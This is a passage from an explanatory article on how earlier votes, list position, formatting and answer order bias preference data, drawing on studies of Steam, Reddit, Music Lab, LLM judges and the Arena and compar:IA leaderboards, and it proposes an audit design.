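Shuffling the order and averaging the results usually identifies the best single item, because every item gets its share of good and bad positions. It can still mislead a developer who is comparing two groups of items. Suppose group A has two average answers, each with a 50% chance of acceptance, and group B has a strong answer at 88% and a weak one at 12%, so both groups average 50%. Suppose also that judging in sequence makes the judge stricter by the same amount for every answer, enough to cut a 50% chance to 27%. On the scale that Li and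 Ding use, the strong answer falls to 73% and the weak one to 5%. Group B now averages 39% and group A 27%. Collecting more shuffled verdicts doesn't remove this false difference and makes it look more certain.

Separate requests avoid all of these effects, provided that each contains a single answer or pair and no earlier verdicts. They cost more because the developer has to send the instructions every time. They also remove the comparison with the rest of the batch, which can help a judge apply a consistent standard. For preference data, each pair of answers already provides a comparison, so there is little reason to show the judge its verdicts on other pairs.

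An AI judge's verdict on a pair of answers can also depend on their order. In the study by Awuni and colleagues, swapping the two answers reversed the verdict in 55% of cases. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that stronger judges do better, but that one of the strongest it tested still changed 14.7% of its verdicts. A developer can ask about each pair in both orders, using separate requests so that the first verdict can't influence the second.

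LLM judges that never see each other's verdicts can still make the same mistakes, because they learned from similar data or belong to the same model family. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* found that, for this reason, majority votes among LLM judges improved accuracy less than expected. If the errors of nine judges have a pairwise correlation of 0.3, averaging their scores reduces random error only as much as averaging the scores of about 2.6 independent judges would (9/(1 + 8 × 0.3)).

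## Ways to collect and correct votes

The simplest way to stop people from following earlier votes is to hide the score until they have voted. As Glenski and Weninger describe it, Wu and Huberman compared a platform that showed earlier ratings before people voted with one that showed them only afterwards. Opinions followed regular patterns when the ratings were hidden, but when people could see them, opinions tended to end up either neutral or in a polarized consensus, with new ratings reinforcing the earlier ones. The platforms may also have attracted different people, so hiding the ratings may not explain the whole difference.

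### Hiding scores

Steam, a large online store for computer games, provides better evidence because it changed how users submit reviews. Only people who own a game can review it, and they either recommend it or don't. Until October 2019, they had to write reviews through the game's store page, which shows the share of positive reviews. An update then let them write a review in a pop-up window without visiting that page.

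*Social Influence in Online Reviews* (Di Lizia, 2024) studied 249 popular games, using only reviewers who were active both before and after the update. When a game's average was 10 points higher, the next review was 5.4 percentage points more likely to be positive before the update and 2.8 points more likely afterwards. Some of the remaining link exists because similar people buy similar games, and some reviewers had probably seen the average when they bought the game.

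Games with low ratings gained most from the change. The chance of a positive review rose by about 13 percentage points for a game with an average of 50%, but hardly at all for one near 100%. A low average had apparently made reviewers harsher, while a high one had little effect. That is the reverse of the news-site experiment, where only the false upvotes had a lasting effect.

Hiding the average didn't reduce participation on Steam. The daily number of reviews tripled, presumably because the pop-up made reviewing easier. This complicates the evidence, because people who once visited the store page mainly to complain may now also review games they mildly like. That would raise the ratings of low-rated games most, even if nobody had ever followed the average. Di Lizia argues that such selection doesn't explain the result. Studying the same people before and after the change removes part of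 the problem, though one person can still review different games for different reasons.

Reddit has offered a weaker version since 2013. Forum moderators can hide each new comment's score for up to a day, but readers can still sort comments by score to see roughly which score higher. *How Collaborative Filtering Shapes Discussion on Reddit* (Tausczik and Cupani, 2020) found that 34 of 226 forums on programming and data science hid scores, half of them for an hour or less. The study matched these with 34 similar forums that showed scores.

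| | Scores visible | Scores hidden at first |
|---|---|---|
| Posts with at least one reply | 71% | 80% |
| Replies with links, per post | 0.92 | 1.07 |
| Poor replies, per post | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Blocks of code in replies, per post | 0.24 | 0.14 |

Hiding scores may therefore encourage people to join in but give them less reason to do laborious work such as writing code. The comparison wasn't an experiment, so the forums may differ in ways the matching missed. Replies counted as "poor" if moderators deleted them or they scored zero or less, so this measure depends partly on how people voted. Reddit doesn't publish the time of each vote, so Tausczik and Cupani couldn't test whether hiding scores reduced herding.

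Hiding scores for an hour can cover most of the voting in a busy thread but almost none in a slow one. A site could instead hide the score until an item has a set number of votes. Suppose 60% of independent voters prefer the heat answer in the bolt thread. The oil answer would be ahead in 40% of cases after one hidden vote, 17% after ten, and about 2% after 100. Later readers may still copy the votes they see, but the leading answer will usually be the one most independent voters prefer. For this to work, the forum also has to shuffle the answers while the score is hidden.

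Some people need the vote counts. When Reddit stopped showing separate counts of upvotes and downvotes, The Daily Dot quoted a user whose monthly flag contest counted only upvotes and who now had to consider changing the rules. Delaying the display of the counts would have caused less trouble.

The owner of a public leaderboard can't hide the ranking from voters, but can update it in batches, say once a month. Everyone who votes in March then sees the same February ranking, so the March votes can't influence one another through it. Batches also allow a rough check of whether voters follow the ranking. If they do, a model that moves up should start winning more often just after publication, although the news may also bring in different visitors. February's ranking can still sway the March votes, so batching only slows the feedback, and customers have to wait longer to learn how new models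 compare. There seems to be no experiment comparing batches with continuous updates, so the case for batches rests on reasoning.

### Shuffling the order and hiding names

Hiding scores doesn't help an answer so far down the page that nobody sees it. Lerman and Hogg (2014), in *Leveraging Position Bias to Improve Peer Recommendation*, measured the effect of list order alone. They paid people on Mechanical Turk to recommend stories from a list of 100 science stories, without showing any vote counts. Some people saw the stories in an order shuffled separately for each person. Others saw the most recommended stories first, the most recently recommended first, a fixed order, or the same fixed order reversed.

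A story at the top got about five times as much attention as one lower down. When the most recommended stories came first, the list almost stopped changing after about 50 people. Lerman and Hogg ran that version twice in parallel. Among the most appealing quarter of the stories, votes in the two runs were not significantly correlated. Participants didn't know how others had voted, so sorting alone can make a story's success unpredictable.

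The size of the position effect is less certain. Lerman and Hogg kept the votes of 1,518 people and discarded those of more than 1,000 others, most of whom had recommended over 20 stories and seemed to be clicking carelessly. Some of them may have read further down the list than everyone else. If so, leaving them out would make position look more important than it is.

Random order gives the fairest measure of appeal but makes the page worse to read. Only about a fifth of the first 20 stories in a shuffled list are among the 20 most appealing. With the most recommended stories first, the share was at least two-fifths for most people. Putting the most recently recommended stories first was a compromise. It measured appeal more accurately than sorting by popularity but was less effective at bringing good stories to the top. A forum could shuffle the answers for a small random share of readers,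 take training labels only from their votes, and use a different order for everyone else.

Hiding model names has even fewer drawbacks, provided that voters can judge the answers themselves. How well it works depends on how many models a voter has to guess between. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, report that 19% of the decisive votes in their data from compar:IA, the French comparison site, came from pairs of models that visitors had picked. These visitors presumably knew which two models were competing, but not which had written each answer. With only two models to choose from, a guess based on style is right at least half the time.

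### What side-by-side comparison resists

Showing two answers side by side removes most of the competition for attention, and randomly assigning their sides keeps position from systematically favoring either answer. Zilinskas and colleagues found no sign of a side advantage on compar:IA, where answer A won 49.94% of decisive votes.

But the format can't undo influence from before voters arrived, and it doesn't protect against a taste they all share or against both options being bad. It also doesn't show how much better the winner was. Overton, Evangelidis and Vosgerau found that people who learn that 90% prefer product A to product B assume that A is much better liked on average, when it is probably liked only slightly more. If nine people out of ten give A a 7.2 and B a 7.0, and the tenth does the opposite, 90% prefer A, but its average lead is only 0.16 points. If each person then gave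 B an extra 0.3 points for a neater layout, everyone would prefer B. Small shared tastes therefore affect pairwise votes most when the answers are almost equally good.

### Weighting by the chance of being seen

If a site has already collected votes from a sorted list, it can try to correct for the order afterwards. Hogg and Lerman (2014), in *Disentangling the Effects of Social Signals*, used a simple model for this:

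chance of a vote = chance of being seen at that position × chance of a vote once seen

Suppose 100 people open the bolt thread. Eighty read the heat answer at the top, and 40 of them upvote it. Only 20 reach the oil answer, and 12 of them upvote it. Dividing each answer's votes by its chance of being seen gives 40/0.8 = 50 for heat and 12/0.2 = 60 for oil, which reverses the ranking. But each vote for oil now counts as five, so the correction also magnifies random variation. With only 20 readers, the 60% approval for oil has a margin of error of about 21 points either way.

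The forum also has to know how many people saw each answer. Hogg and Lerman estimated this from shuffled lists, where a good story was equally likely to appear in any position. Estimates from ordinary lists are unreliable because better items tend to be higher. For example, *Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists* (2026) reports that users of a platform for short-term jobs were about 10 percentage points less likely to mark the 16th recommendation as a favorite than the first. The platform hadn't shuffled the list, so part of that drop may be due to better jobs being placed near the top.

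Shuffling all the search results on a commercial site loses business because customers see bad results. *Measurement and applications of position bias in a marketplace search engine* (2022) points out that customers who notice that a list makes no sense may also stop trusting its order, which would make the position effect different from that in the normal list. The researchers instead swapped pairs of results, which leaves most of the page intact.

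Weighting corrects only for differences in how much attention answers get. If some of the 40 people who upvoted the heat answer did so because it already had a high score, their votes still count as much as the others.

### Instrumental variables

The instrumental-variable method that Dev and colleagues applied to Stack Exchange needs only old records, but researchers can't fully test whether an instrument is valid. Even a valid instrument gives only an average effect over many answers. That average can help a site decide whether herding is large enough to worry about, but it can't identify which answers owe their rank to lucky early votes. Dev and colleagues suggest hiding the signals before people vote, or delaying the vote, and note that these changes still need to be tested.

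### Adjusting for style

Leaderboards use a different correction. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced style control on Arena, which adds features of the answers to the Bradley–Terry model:

ln(P/(1 − P)) = a − b + g₁d₁ + g₂d₂ + …

P is the chance that model A beats model B, and a and b are the strengths of the two models. Each d is the difference between their answers in one feature, such as length, and g is the weight of that feature. The strengths and weights are estimated together from the votes. If long answers win more often than the models' strengths alone would predict, length gets a positive weight, and models that write long answers get lower strength estimates than they would without the correction.

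Arena's style control adjusted model ratings for answer length and for the number of headings, bold passages and lists. It divided each difference by the two answers' total, so a 20-word gap counts for much less between answers of 520 and 500 words than between answers of 40 and 20. Length had by far the largest weight, at 0.249, followed by lists at 0.031. Since the differences are in standard deviations, a model should win about 56% of the time against an equally strong rival if its answer is one standard deviation longer. With style control on, GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

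Removing the effect of length also removes whatever quality comes with it. Suppose the heat answer is longer because it warns readers not to use a flame near a fuel line. The warning makes the answer better, but style control would attribute part of its appeal to length. LMSYS acknowledged this problem, giving the example of step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer longer and more accurate.

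Zilinskas and colleagues show how hard this is to avoid. They analyzed 137,293 decisive votes from compar:IA, using only the text each voter could see when voting. In a statistical model that included only formatting, a one-standard-deviation lead in bold text was associated with 19% higher odds of winning, or about 54 wins out of 100 between equally matched AI models. The figure dropped to 11% when they added length and language, because answers with a lot of bold text also tend to be long. Varied vocabulary had a larger association, at 16.8%.

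Adjusting for all of these features moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. The site's live leaderboard has its own style control, and in July 2026 turning it on moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to first and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th. People's expectation that GPT-5.3 would lead isn't evidence that the adjustment is right, though it may make the adjusted ranking more believable to them.

The researchers checked the rankings against tests that don't use votes, including the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The table also includes Arena's unadjusted ranking, which is based on votes.

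| Rank correlation with | Raw votes | Adjusted for formatting | Fully adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index (38 models) | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 |
| GPQA Diamond (32 models) | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 |
| Arena, unadjusted (49 models) | 0.792 | 0.800 | 0.710 |

Adjusting for formatting moved the ranking slightly away from all seven capability tests that the researchers used, though chance could explain each change. If the adjustment had removed only bias, the ranking should have moved closer to the tests. Neither the adjusted ranking nor the original is clearly better. The tests also measure only part of what people want from an answer, since a clear layout can help a reader without making the answer more accurate.

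Bold text might sway people whatever the answer contains, or better answers might be better organized and use bold text to show it. Either could produce the 19%, and no further adjustment of the same records can distinguish between them. Zilinskas and colleagues found that the association with bold text was weaker in conversations of several turns (7%) than in single exchanges (30%). Perhaps people rely less on layout once they have seen more of a model, but they also choose which conversations to continue, so the two groups aren't comparable.

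An experiment could settle the question by randomly assigning people to see the same answer with or without bold text. If the bold version wins more votes, the layout is responsible. Someone still has to decide whether that is a bias, because a layout that makes an answer easier to use is a real advantage. Until then, Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side, so that readers can see which positions depend on the adjustment.

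### A bias in every vote

Suppose two models are equally good, but something other than their answers raises one model's chance of winning each vote from 50% to 52%. That model will win about 52% of the votes. Reweighting the votes, such as by counting the newest ones double or giving each country equal weight, won't remove this bias if it is the same in every group.

Reweighting can help when the bias differs between groups and the site knows which group each vote belongs to. If only half of the voters had seen the leaderboard, the site could count only the other half's votes. Similarly, Arena's weights correct for uneven pairings because Arena knows which models were compared, and pairs of models that haven't changed can reveal rising standards because those standards affect every pair. Each correction uses a recorded difference. A bias that affects every vote leaves no such difference,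 so detecting it takes new votes from people who weren't exposed to it.

### When influence is useful

Most people visit a site to find something good, and earlier votes help them do it. Hogg and Lerman repeated the science-story experiment with vote counts visible. People who saw the counts spent about 40 seconds (20%) less on the task. Among people who opened any full articles, those who saw the counts opened 2.5 on average, compared with 4.3 for those who didn't.

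They also found no significant loss of accuracy from showing counts. When the most recently recommended stories came first, the correlation between votes and appeal was 0.77 without counts and 0.79 with them. When stories were in a fixed order, it was 0.45 without counts and 0.34 with them. That drop could be due to chance, but the experiment was too small to rule out a real loss of accuracy.

Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues (2015) argue in *The Benefits of Social Influence in Optimized Cultural Markets* that visible counts help if the site ranks items well. They simulated Music Lab with 50 songs, which they ranked to give the next visitor the best chance of finding something to download, rather than by number of downloads. Their ranking accounts for each song's estimated quality, meaning how often people download it after hearing it.

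Suppose song X has 100 downloads from 500 plays (20%) and song Y has 40 from 80 (50%). Suppose also that people choose songs in proportion to their download counts, and that second place halves a song's pull. The chance that the next visitor downloads the song they play is

- with X first: (100 × 0.2 + 20 × 0.5)/120 = 25%
- with Y first: (40 × 0.5 + 50 × 0.2)/90 = 33%

Ranking by downloads would put X first, but the ranking by Abeliuk and colleagues puts Y, the better song, first. As Y's download count grows, it attracts more people to Y. Abeliuk and colleagues proved that, if the site knows the songs' quality, expected downloads per visitor never fall over time. So on average, this ranking with visible counts brings more downloads than any ranking without counts.

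Real sites only partly meet the proof's assumptions. A site has to estimate quality from its visitors' behavior. The simulations began with ten trial plays of each song, and a song that half of all listeners would download has about a 5% chance of getting two or fewer downloads from those plays. Further plays correct such errors, but only if the site records the plays. A forum records how many people upvoted an answer, but usually not how many read it.

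Good songs with dull titles can also lose. Suppose song 1 has a quality of 0.6 and a title appeal of 0.2, while song 2 has a quality of 0.4 and an appeal of 0.5. Song 1 is in first place, and second place gets 80% as much attention. Multiplying attention, appeal and quality gives 1 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 for song 1 and 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.16 for song 2, so song 2 will overtake song 1. When Abeliuk and colleagues gave the best songs the worst titles, their ranking no longer found the best song every time, though it still favored one of the top four.

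A more serious problem is that their model assumes counts affect what people play but not what they like. When Hogg and Lerman tested this, people recommended 50% of the articles they opened without seeing counts and 66% when counts were shown. The increase also appeared when they compared the same articles in both conditions, and it was larger for articles with many votes. But the instructions asked people to recommend important topics, which gave them more reason to consider other people's views than someone choosing a song has. Abeliuk and colleagues point out that downloads still increase if popularity makes songs seem better. However, the download rate would then not measure what people would choose on their own, which is what preference data should measure.

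In the model, each song also has the same quality for everybody. *Beyond the Stars* (Bohren, Hakimov and Santos-Pinto, 2025) tested what happens when tastes differ. According to the 2026 version, participants chose between a safe option and two popular culture quizzes that paid more if they did well. Ratings helped when everyone agreed on which option was better. When different quizzes suited different people, ordinary ratings didn't improve their choices, but ratings from people of the same type did.

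A site can show popularity to help people find something to read or hear, but hide it from a random group of users and collect its preference data from them. That group gets a slightly worse page.

### A worked audit

A leaderboard's owner can audit whether seeing the ranking changes blind votes. Voters don't see the models' names, but someone who has just read that a certain model leads may recognize its style and favor it. The audit uses pairs of about equally strong models, with one ranked slightly above the other, and measures how often the higher-ranked model wins.

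The site randomly shows the ranking to half of its visitors before they vote and hides it from the rest. It should assign people rather than single votes, because nobody can forget a ranking they have already seen. A shift from 50% to 52% is worth looking for, since it would add about 14 points to a model's score on Arena. The usual formula for the number of votes in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.52 × 0.48)/(0.52 − 0.50)² ≈ 9,800

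The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the shift if it is real. Because the size of the shift is squared, detecting a shift half as large takes four times as many votes.

The formula treats votes as independent, but one person's votes tend to resemble each other. If everyone votes five times and the correlation between a person's votes is 0.05, the required number of votes grows by a factor of 1 + 4 × 0.05 = 1.2. Each group then needs about 11,800 votes from roughly 2,350 people. If only half of the people shown the ranking look at it, a 2-point effect on those who do becomes a 1-point difference between the groups, which takes about 39,000 votes per group to detect, before allowing for repeat voters. A short question about the ranking would show how many people had read it. The owner should still compare the full groups as assigned, because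 people who read rankings may vote differently anyway.

Some visitors in the hidden group will know the ranking from elsewhere, so the audit also needs an independent panel of people who don't follow AI leaderboards to judge the same pairs of answers without seeing the models' names. A panel that casts 1,000 votes has a margin of error of about 3 points, so it can reveal only a large bias. The panel has to be as large as the other groups to detect a 2-point gap.

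| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Ranking shown: 52%. Hidden: 50%. Panel: 50% | The ranking sways votes. The site should hide it from voters and count only votes from people who didn't see it. |
| All three at 50% | Any effect is probably smaller than 2 points, since the margin of error between two groups of 9,800 is 1.4 points. |
| Shown and hidden: 52%. Panel: 50% | Showing the ranking adds little, but visitors share something that the panel doesn't, such as a taste or earlier knowledge of the ranking. |
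| Ranking shown: 48%. Hidden: 50% | Voters judge the leader more harshly. This is social influence but not herding. |

In the third case, the owner could ask visitors which model they think leads. If only those who correctly name the leading model favor it, reputation is the more likely cause. If everyone favors it, taste is more likely, and the next step would be to experiment with the answers' layout.

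This design shows whether a ranking sways votes, but not whether early votes determine which model ends up first. To test for this path dependence, the site needs parallel groups, each with a ranking built only from its own votes. It could randomly assign participants to eight groups of 2,450 votes each, and start four with model A ahead and four with model B ahead. The owner should tell participants afterwards that the starting order was artificial. Random assignment avoids a weakness of Lederrey and West's comparison of two beer sites, which may have had users with different tastes.

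Chance alone would give the eight final shares a standard deviation of about 1 point. If they vary by 3 or 4 points and the models that started ahead are still ahead, early votes matter. If the gap between the two sets of groups was shrinking, more votes will help, though perhaps slowly. If it stayed the same, the site should restart the voting with the ranking hidden. If all the groups agree with one another but differ from the people who never saw a ranking, the ranking is pushing every group in the same direction, and the order of the early votes isn't the problem.
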